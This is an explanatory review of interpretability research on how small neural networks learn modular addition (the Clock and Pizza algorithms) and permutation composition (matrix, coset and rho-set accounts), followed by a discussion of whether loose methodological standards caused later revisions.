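Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on the same task learn the same features or algorithms. If it is true, researchers who work out how one network does a task also learn about many others. Modular addition is a cleaner test of universality than the two Othello networks, which differed in how consistently they tracked the board but had also trained on different games. With modular addition, researchers can train many small networks on the same sums and check every possible input.

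Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In 2023, one team described the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for this task. A second team then found what looked like a different algorithm in a very similar network. In 2025, a third group argued that the two algorithms were the same.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs quickly but needed about 10,000 passes through the data to get the others right, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues said that they had fully reverse engineered the result. Their algorithm, now usually called the Clock, has three steps:

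1. Place each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, here (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. Add the angles by multiplying these values.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the result.

The second step uses two trigonometric identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

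sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

This point is at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. In the third step, 1 scores 1, 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1.

The second-highest score is close to the right answer's score of 1, and with 113 numbers it would be 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes, called frequencies. On a second clock face, where each hour is a step of 150 degrees instead of 30, the numbers 1 and 2 are far apart, and 2 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and every other number at most 1. The network that adds modulo 113 used five frequencies.

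Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies throughout the network. Ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, closely matched the functions of a + b that the algorithm needs. A weighted sum of the cosine scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent.

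They analysed one network in detail and reported broadly consistent results for other primes, numbers of layers and amounts of training data. All the networks were transformers with ordinary attention. In their account, the attention and MLP layers do the multiplication together, and two of the four attention heads produce some of the products.

### The Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, giving both input numbers the same weight regardless of their values. Before its MLP, the constant-attention network can therefore do little more than add the numbers' embeddings (the vectors it stores for them). Both networks learned addition modulo 59 perfectly.

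Zhong and colleagues concluded that the constant-attention network uses the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees clockwise from 12, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, but close to the rim, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is directly opposite, at 195 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 on the clock have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

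To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, since 2 × 15 and 2 × 195 degrees both point to 1 o'clock. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP can easily compute an absolute value by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If a, b and c now stand for angles, the scores of the two algorithms are:

Clock: cos(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

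The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums of 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still be as low as 0.03. Using several circles helps because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the network got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three.

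### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses match if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, as in the Pizza, but generally differ if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, which is the effect the Pizza's extra factor would have.

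When each circle was analyzed separately, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

The gradient result is less informative than it looks, because a network that adds the two embeddings at the start will respond to them almost identically whatever it does next. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81 percent of the variance in the other's logits, so the 75 percent figure does not mean that the network is three-quarters Clock. The 99 percent figure is well above 81 percent, which makes it good evidence for the Pizza formula. Nanda and colleagues' 95 percent likewise suggests that their network's output was closer to the Clock than to a pure Pizza.

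Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention ranged from constant to ordinary. Networks were more likely to learn the Clock when their attention was closer to ordinary, and more likely to learn the Pizza when they were wider. Some seemed to be hybrids, perhaps using different algorithms on different circles. After several attempts, a wide network with ordinary attention also learned the Pizza, so constant attention is not required for it.

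Most networks may use neither of these two algorithms. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that learned the task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was 6 to 12 percent among networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the others for future work.

### One strategy behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two have no common factor. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10.

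A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so a network uses groups of numbers that are close together on one of its circles. On the clock face with 30-degree steps, the neighbours of 1 are 12 and 2. With 150-degree steps, they are 6 and 8. If one neuron responds to 12, 1 and 2 and another responds to 6, 1 and 8, only the answer 1 activates both.

If this account is right, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs and in transformers with constant or ordinary attention. The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, where the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with it, which allow an exact version of the method.

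In the first layer of every design, the input to almost every neuron was close to a sum of two waves, one for each number:

neuron input = cos(a + φ) + cos(b + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the neuron responds to most. In many training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not lower the network's accuracy, though later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b.

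The shared strategy is compatible with the finding of two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write in different ways, and say that Clock and Pizza circuits could both carry it out. In an appendix, they place the strategy at the neuroscientist David Marr's computational level, which describes the problem that a system solves. Every accurate network solves the same problem, so the claim that they share a strategy would add almost no information without the predictions about frequencies.

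### The same disc in both networks

A second paper by most of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), made a stronger claim. They examined one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking in each at the inputs, before the ReLU, to neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the number pairs formed a disc. The Pizza algorithm predicts a disc, because midpoints lie inside the circle. If attention had already added the angles, as in Zhong and colleagues' version of the Clock, the pairs would have formed a ring.

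The phases explain the shape. If φ and ψ are equal, the neuron's input becomes

(cos a + cos b) cos φ − (sin a + sin b) sin φ

and depends on the two numbers only through the sum of their points on the circle. If the phases are independent, the neurons together receive both positions in full, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The ring cannot arise in either case.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks for each of four designs. In networks with constant and ordinary attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close, a sign of nearly equal phases. MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side had widely varying phases and formed a torus. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice", and that Zhong and colleagues' networks are no longer a counterexample to universality.

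### Whether the disc settles the question

The disc is evidence about the algorithm. If the neurons of a one-layer network received only the midpoint, the network could not determine the answer when the midpoint was at the centre of the circle, and its scores would probably be weaker nearby. But two dimensions that explain 99 percent of the variance may still leave out something the network uses.

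One 2023 result suggests that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention add differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each network, the ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the two numbers, but the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at some distances. Other frequencies cannot explain the difference, because the test had removed them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not repeat this test, but their appendix contains a likely explanation. In networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also receive the product that the Clock needs, a term that depends directly on a + b. The researchers describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to supply this term to every neuron.

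The later study repeated the two measurements from 2023 and interpreted them as signs of how much the phases differ. Networks that add the embeddings were at one extreme, and networks that receive them side by side were at the other. The ordinary-attention networks were spread widely in between, and neither measurement always separated them from the constant-attention networks. This counts against a clean division into two types.

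The measurements still partly separated the two groups. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a statistical distance between them of about 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which their table labels a very strong difference, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. In the same appendix, they describe the two designs as "very close to each other under all metrics" and conclude that both are far from plain vector addition. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that all three designs perform equivalent computations.

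The disc is also compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues reported, because they found the functions of a + b in the MLP's activations after the ReLU, and a ReLU can create products that were absent from its input. The reanalysis is mainly evidence against the version of the Clock in which attention does all the multiplying.

### Results from 2026

Two theoretical papers help explain how a network can produce the Clock's output without the Clock's first step. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU network can do modular addition without attention if each neuron has independent phases for the two numbers. In the second paper's construction, a neuron's output weights depend on the sum of its phases. Averaging over many neurons cancels the effect of a − b and leaves a score that depends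 only on a + b − c, as in the Clock. If each neuron's two phases were equal, the effect of a − b would remain, as in the Pizza. The two algorithms could therefore be the ends of a range, and a network's place in it would depend on how closely its phases match.

Sager and colleagues got results consistent with this when they used many different methods to train MLPs that receive the two numbers side by side. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network that generalised, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula explained almost no further variance. Although these networks have no attention, they are closer to the Clock by the 2023 measurements than the original Clock network was.

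Sager and colleagues say that all of the networks learned the same algorithm, meaning that they used frequencies in the same way. The circuit, their term for how neurons carry out the algorithm, varied a lot. One training method spread the work over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, and another over 254. The Clock formula explained 57 percent of the variance in the first network's logits and 42 percent in the second's. The fitted formula gave the right answer to every held-out sum on its own, so it may be enough to explain the networks' accuracy, but it leaves much of their output unexplained.

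How researchers order the numbers can also affect whether two networks seem to use the same method. Earlier studies had found that transformers use all frequencies for multiplication modulo a prime but only a few for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) wrote the numbers as powers of one base and reordered them by exponent, so that multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In this order, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 used only four main frequencies, and 97 percent of its neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Nguyen calls the method a Clock but did not test it against the Pizza.

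Few of these papers accept the conclusion that the Clock does not occur. Barez and colleagues still describe the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities in their November 2026 survey. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains why training arranges the embeddings and output weights in circles, but this does not favour either algorithm, because both start from circles.

### The answer at each level of description

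Whether the networks learn the same algorithm depends on what researchers compare:

| Level | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Overall strategy | Mostly. They combine several frequencies to single out the answer. |
| Inputs to the first ReLU | Nearly, for constant and ordinary attention. MLPs that receive the numbers side by side differ. |
| Effect of a − b on the output | No, but the differences are a matter of degree. |
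| Frequencies and neurons | No. They vary with the random seed and the training method. |

Nanda and colleagues' description still fits the output of the network they analysed, but the broader claim that networks in general learn the Clock is false. Researchers disagree about whether there are two separate algorithms, and a continuous range probably fits the evidence better. McCracken and colleagues' strategy is the best candidate for one that all the networks share, though it omits most of what a circuit-level explanation would contain.

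The 2025 replacement test did not quite settle the dispute over the disc. Networks stayed accurate when fitted waves replaced their neurons, but the Clock and the Pizza are both accurate, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Researchers could restrict the first-layer inputs of the released Clock network to the disc and measure distance irrelevance again. A fall from 0.85 towards the Pizza's 0.17 would mean that the 1 percent of the variance outside the disc had made the network a Clock.

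## Two incompatible accounts of how networks multiply permutations

The published explanations of how networks combine permutations differ more than the Clock and the Pizza, which are both ways of adding on a circle and may be connected by a continuous range of algorithms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found almost no sign of this. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found structure that both teams had missed in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, but their explanation covers only about half of the networks they trained.

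### Shuffles, cosets and representations

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of cards laid out in a row. Five cards have 120 possible permutations, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single one of those 120. The result can depend on the order. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, while swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB.

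The shuffles of five cards form a group called S5. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, where one member changes nothing, every member can be undone by some member, and the bracketing of a longer combination doesn't matter. The numbers modulo 113 are also a group under addition. In the S5 task, a network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

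Some of the shuffles form a smaller group, called a subgroup. For example, 24 of them leave the card in place 5 where it is, and doing one of these after another also leaves it there. The remaining shuffles fall into four more sets of 24, according to where they move that card. These five sets are the cosets of the subgroup. Grouping the shuffles by which card ends up in place 1 also gives five cosets. The 60 even shuffles, which consist of an even number of swaps, form another subgroup, and the 60 odd ones form its other coset.

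A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for the two members combined. With three cards, each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. With five cards, each shuffle corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges a list of five numbers. None of these matrices changes a list whose numbers are all equal. The lists whose numbers sum to zero form a separate four-dimensional space, and the 4 × 4 matrices that describe how shuffles rearrange them are called the standard representation.

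The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Multiplying the standard matrices by these signs gives a second four-dimensional representation, called standard-sign.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm for combining members a and b of any finite group, using a representation ρ:

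1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

If c is correct, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. With five cards, the correct answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

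The main network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and trained on S5. Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence that it used this algorithm:

- Logits: the scores that the algorithm predicts from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Keeping only this part lowered the test loss by 70 percent.
- Lookup table: the same two representations explained almost all the variance in the vectors that the network stores for its inputs, and 94 percent in its output weights.
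- Neurons: 7 neurons dealt with the sign representation and 119 with the standard one, and 2 never fired. The researchers could recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations almost exactly.
- Ablations: removing the standard ρ(ab) from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

Chughtai and colleagues then examined networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds each. All the networks seemed to use the algorithm, but with different representations. The researchers took this as evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share general principles, and against "strong" universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

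Two results did not fit this account easily. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(ab) explained only 11.3 percent of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained most of the rest. In 50 runs on S5, networks learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, even though the two have the same dimension and standard-sign performs better for the same total size of weights.

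### Detecting cosets

Stander and colleagues noticed that a neuron's input, before the ReLU, took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset of one subgroup. One of their examples shows how such a neuron could help to combine shuffles. It tests whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. Let k be the place where the first shuffle puts that card, and let j be the place from which the second shuffle takes the card that ends up in place 1. The two shuffles together move the card from 5 to 1 only if j = k. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5 and computes

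output = ReLU(value of j − value of k)

If j is 2 and k is 4, the output is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the card from place 5 does not end up in place 1. If j equals k, the output is 0. It is also 0 when j has the lower value, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to cover those cases. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify the shuffle.

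To find out how common these neurons were, the researchers trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the shuffles of six cards. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup (156 in S5 and 1,455 in S6) for the one within whose cosets the neuron's input varied least. More than 99.2 percent of neurons met their criterion for following cosets, most of them almost perfectly. When they removed the neurons that failed it, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 98 or 99 percent in the other two.

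They also changed the networks to test predictions of the coset account. Reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions should not hurt performance, because the difference is still zero only when j = k, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Reversing the sign of only one input's contribution should make the test for j = k fail, and accuracy fell to 0 percent. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, because one neuron can then detect a mismatch in either direction, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

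Stander and colleagues accepted some of the 2023 evidence but explained it differently. They agreed that the logits match the traces, and proved that counting shared cosets produces the same correlation. For the standard representation, the trace score is the number of cards that c and the correct answer put in the same place, minus one. The number of the 25 cosets that contain both shuffles equals the number of cards they put in the same place, so the two methods rank the answers identically.

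Like "A Toy Model of Universality", "Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" found that the weights were concentrated on particular representations, but it attributed this to the cosets. It found no evidence of a lookup table of matrices or of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the "matrices" are just 1 and −1. Its ablations, which differed from the earlier paper's, showed that the coset neurons were essential.

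Some of their results directly favoured cosets. The output weights of neurons that followed the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 percent. The correlation was about zero for neurons that followed different but equivalent subgroups, such as the subgroup that fixes card 1 and the one that fixes card 2, even though these neurons often shared a representation.

### Sets of vectors that a shuffle rearranges

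Wu and colleagues found that each neuron they examined fitted both descriptions. Its weights were combinations of the entries of a single irreducible representation ρ and were also constant on cosets. They proved that a function has both properties only if it comes from what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute.

The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for three cards. For five cards, the standard representation has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place in the row. If a shuffle moves the card in place 2 to place 4, its matrix turns the second vector into the fourth. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, bᵢ and bⱼ. When the network combines a shuffle y with a later shuffle x, the neuron's input is

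bᵢ·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)bⱼ

where a is a fixed vector shared by all the neurons in the circuit. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example can be the dot products of a with the five vectors, so the formula includes that neuron as a special case. It also supplies what the coset account left open, because it specifies how the values in different neurons are related and what the output weights should be. The output weight for an answer z is −bᵢ·ρ(z)bⱼ, which lowers the score of answers that move the card in place j to place i.

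Together, the 25 neurons give every wrong answer a penalty and the right answer none. For each card, the circuit compares the place where y put it with the place from which x would have to take it for the answer to be right. The penalty is the sum of the positive differences in value between these places. With the example values, the penalty is 8 for an answer that swaps the cards y put in places 1 and 5, and 2 for one that swaps the cards in places 1 and 2. The circuit computes these penalties without ever multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices.

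This also suggests why networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. In standard-sign, an odd permutation reverses the vectors as well as rearranging them, so the smallest ρ-set contains the five vectors and their opposites. A complete circuit then needs 10 × 10 = 100 of the 128 available neurons, instead of 25. The six-dimensional representation, which networks never learned in the 2023 runs, would need 400.

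Wu and colleagues report that the order of these set sizes matches the order in which networks favoured the representations. The match is less informative in the middle of the ranking, where networks learned standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations about equally often, although complete circuits would need 100, 36 and 144 neurons. Since 144 is more than the network had, some of the learned circuits must have been incomplete or worked in another way.

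### Testing an explanation with a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 inputs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. If an explanation captures how the network works, it should provide a shortcut. Their method, called a compact proof, has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
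2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its best score for a wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3.

If the idealised network's lead is 5 and the real network's errors can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the errors could reduce it by 6, the method can't guarantee that the network is right on that input, even if it is. A false explanation can therefore make the bound useless, but the bound will still be true. The ρ-set circuit makes step 2 very fast because the idealised network has the same lead on every input, so the researchers only need to run it once.

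They trained 100 networks on S5, which were essentially always right.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

For ρ-sets, the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks and zero for roughly half, a split that the average doesn't show. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many networks did not fit their explanation. In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Among the 55 percent of networks with neither problem, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7 percent.

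The explanation covered even fewer networks for A5, the group of even shuffles of five cards, where 78 percent had at least one of the two problems. Both earlier descriptions of individual neurons still fitted all the S5 networks, so those descriptions can be correct without explaining how the neurons work together.

The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. Stander and colleagues did not specify the output weights or mention the network's bias terms, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about the missing details. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic, and that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. They did not build a separate proof method for the matrix account, which does not specify what the ReLUs compute. The time in the table excludes the work of finding the ρ-sets in each network.

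### The same interventions without cosets

Wu and colleagues then repeated the coset interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and zero alone, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm that Stander and colleagues described. If the interventions were good evidence for that algorithm, at least some of them should have given different results here.

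| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 | Loss on S5 | Loss modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
| Exchange the two inputs' stored vectors | 1% | 3.85% | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 0% | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |

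Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Stander and colleagues had called the improvement with absolute values "a very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict. Wu and colleagues explain it more simply. ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|, and in a ρ-set circuit the x parts cancel when the neurons' outputs are added. Replacing ReLU(x) with |x| therefore just doubles the useful part of the activations, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

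The control rules out exact cosets modulo 53, but a looser version of the account could still hold. McCracken and colleagues describe the sets of nearby numbers in their account of modular addition as "approximate cosets", and argue that these connect modular addition with the coset circuits in permutation networks. On that view, we should expect similar results in the two groups. Even so, the interventions cannot show that a network uses the exact cosets in the 2024 account.

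### Theory and tests from 2026

Work in 2026 has explained more about why individual neurons specialise than about how they combine. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The neuron's weights also take a restricted form, equivalent to multiplying ρ(g), the representation's matrix for the group element g, by a fixed vector on each side. Wu and colleagues had measured the same form in their networks.

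The theorem does not show which account is correct. It assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Since (p + q)² contains the product 2pq, such neurons can multiply matrix entries directly, which makes the 2023 algorithm much easier to carry out. The proof also assumes that the network trains on every pair of inputs, and it uses an approximation that is valid while the logits are small. He and colleagues proved that the resulting network is always right for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, but they rely on experiments for other groups.

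Their results also make it less clear which representations a network learns. With four cards, their networks tended to learn higher-dimensional representations, because random starting weights give these a larger initial share. In the 2023 runs with five cards, networks never learned the highest-dimensional representation. The two studies used different activation functions and training methods, so both results may be right. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the choice of representations as an open problem for mathematicians.

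In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for group structure with linear probes, which could detect whether both inputs belonged to certain subgroups. This is weak support for the coset account, because in one of the two designs the probe could learn the answer from the raw input, which has a separate position for each member of the group. The networks also showed no sign of having learned the role of the identity element, which leaves any member it is combined with unchanged. When a member g was left out of training, the networks could not reliably combine it with the identity to get g. This failure is consistent with all three accounts, since they all depend on weights learned separately for each input.

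Researchers continue to build on the matrix account. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends it to multiplication modulo certain numbers, where some elements have no inverse, and reports that the extended account explains a substantial fraction of the logits. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) still cites the 2023 study as evidence that the model learned the proposed algorithm.

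### Why full access did not prevent the conflict

Stander and colleagues found the work difficult even with every possible input, a small network and a thoroughly studied task. They concluded that more than one theory can fit the same observations. In this case the theories overlap even more than the dispute suggests, because the answers to the 25 questions about which card goes where are exactly the entries of the 5 × 5 matrix for the combined shuffle. A layer that answers them therefore also contains the standard representation of ab, and a researcher can extract ρ(ab) from that layer whether or not the network computed it by multiplying matrices.

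The 11.3 percent figure from 2023 could have helped to separate the accounts. The variance of the example coset neuron, which uses evenly spaced values, splits up in almost the same way as that of the neurons Chughtai and colleagues measured:

| Share of a neuron's variance | Measured in 2023 | Example coset neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(a) | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| ρ(b) | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| ρ(ab) | 11.3% | 11.8% |
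| Unexplained | 12.1% | 10.6% |

Chughtai and colleagues guessed that the unexplained part was a side effect of using a ReLU to multiply. Comparing two values with a ReLU accounts for all four numbers without any multiplication.

Their replacement test could not have revealed this. They replaced the relevant part of the neurons' activations with the exact entries of ρ(ab), and the loss fell by 70 percent. This shows that the later layer needs only ρ(ab), but not how the neurons produce it, which is the point in dispute. To test that, they would have had to build neurons that multiply the matrices and compare those neurons' weights with the trained ones. Wu and colleagues ran the check missing from the coset account by repeating the interventions on a network that could not be using cosets.

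The 2023 findings about logits and representations are still valid, but in the networks with complete ρ-set circuits, another description explains the hidden layer better than matrix multiplication does. The coset account describes the individual neurons in those networks correctly but doesn't explain how they work together. For the other half of the S5 networks, nobody has yet published an explanation detailed enough to guarantee that they get the right answers.

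## Whether looser standards caused the revisions

A later test that overturns or narrows a published claim shows that the original researchers' standards were too loose only if four premises hold. Each premise fits some of the revised claims better than others.

| Premise | A case that supports it | A case that resists it |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter check existed at the time | Researchers in 2023 could have compared sparse autoencoders with well-trained linear probes. | Nobody in 2022 could have separated induction heads from function-vector heads, which nobody had yet described. |
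| The check was affordable | Li and colleagues had both Othello networks and could generate as many games as they needed to compare them. | A full completeness test of the indirect-object circuit would have meant removing about 67 million different sets of heads. |
| The check would have exposed the problem | Trying "Thursday" would have shown that the "days of the week" neuron did not respond to every day. | A closer match to the matrix of the combined permutation would not have helped, because a network that detects cosets produces the same matrix. |
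| The authors claimed more than their evidence showed | Meng and colleagues wrote that their edits suggested an accurate understanding of how a model stores facts. | Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features. |

Even if all four premises hold for a claim, they explain only why that claim was revised. To conclude that looser standards caused the revisions in general, we would also need to know that claims published under stricter standards needed revising less often.

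### Checks that were old and cheap

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the scan that some passed the test for activity by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which an interpretability method finds an explanation in a network that cannot contain one, such as a network with random weights.

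Researchers have compared trained networks with random ones since at least 2018, before most of the claims in dispute. The paper turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B random copies, then compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test doesn't require training another network, and some related controls take no more compute than a single run of the model.

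With 100 random copies per task, the test gave three different results:

- Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random copies.
- Probes for parts of speech passed only in BERT's middle layers.
- Probes for the locations of places passed in the final layers of Pythia-160M, even though the random copies kept the trained word embeddings.

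A failed test means that the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything the layers learned. A layer may still contain the information, much of which is already available from the individual words.

Estimating the uncertainty of a score is also fairly cheap. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a typical evaluation as a few thousand interventions summarised in a single number, often by researchers who watch the results come in and adjust the test as they go. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number of tests needed to get within ε of the true average, with a probability δ of missing it:

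n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Getting within 0.05 of the true value with 95 percent confidence takes 738 tests if the researcher fixes that number in advance. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid when researchers keep checking the results. Under these intervals, some apparent differences between methods on indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 Small had no statistical support.

Other checks require much more computation. Measuring the exact effect of every connection in a model takes two runs per connection for each prompt, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients.

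### Problems that a stricter check would miss

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much automatically discovered circuits depend on the data. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with repeats, from the original dataset, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three tasks and three models, pairs of these circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 in their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

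Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. For the indirect-object task in one Llama model, one circuit's overlap with the median circuit was only 0.07. But the circuits in that comparison had just 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. The instability of such poor circuits is little evidence that good ones are unstable.

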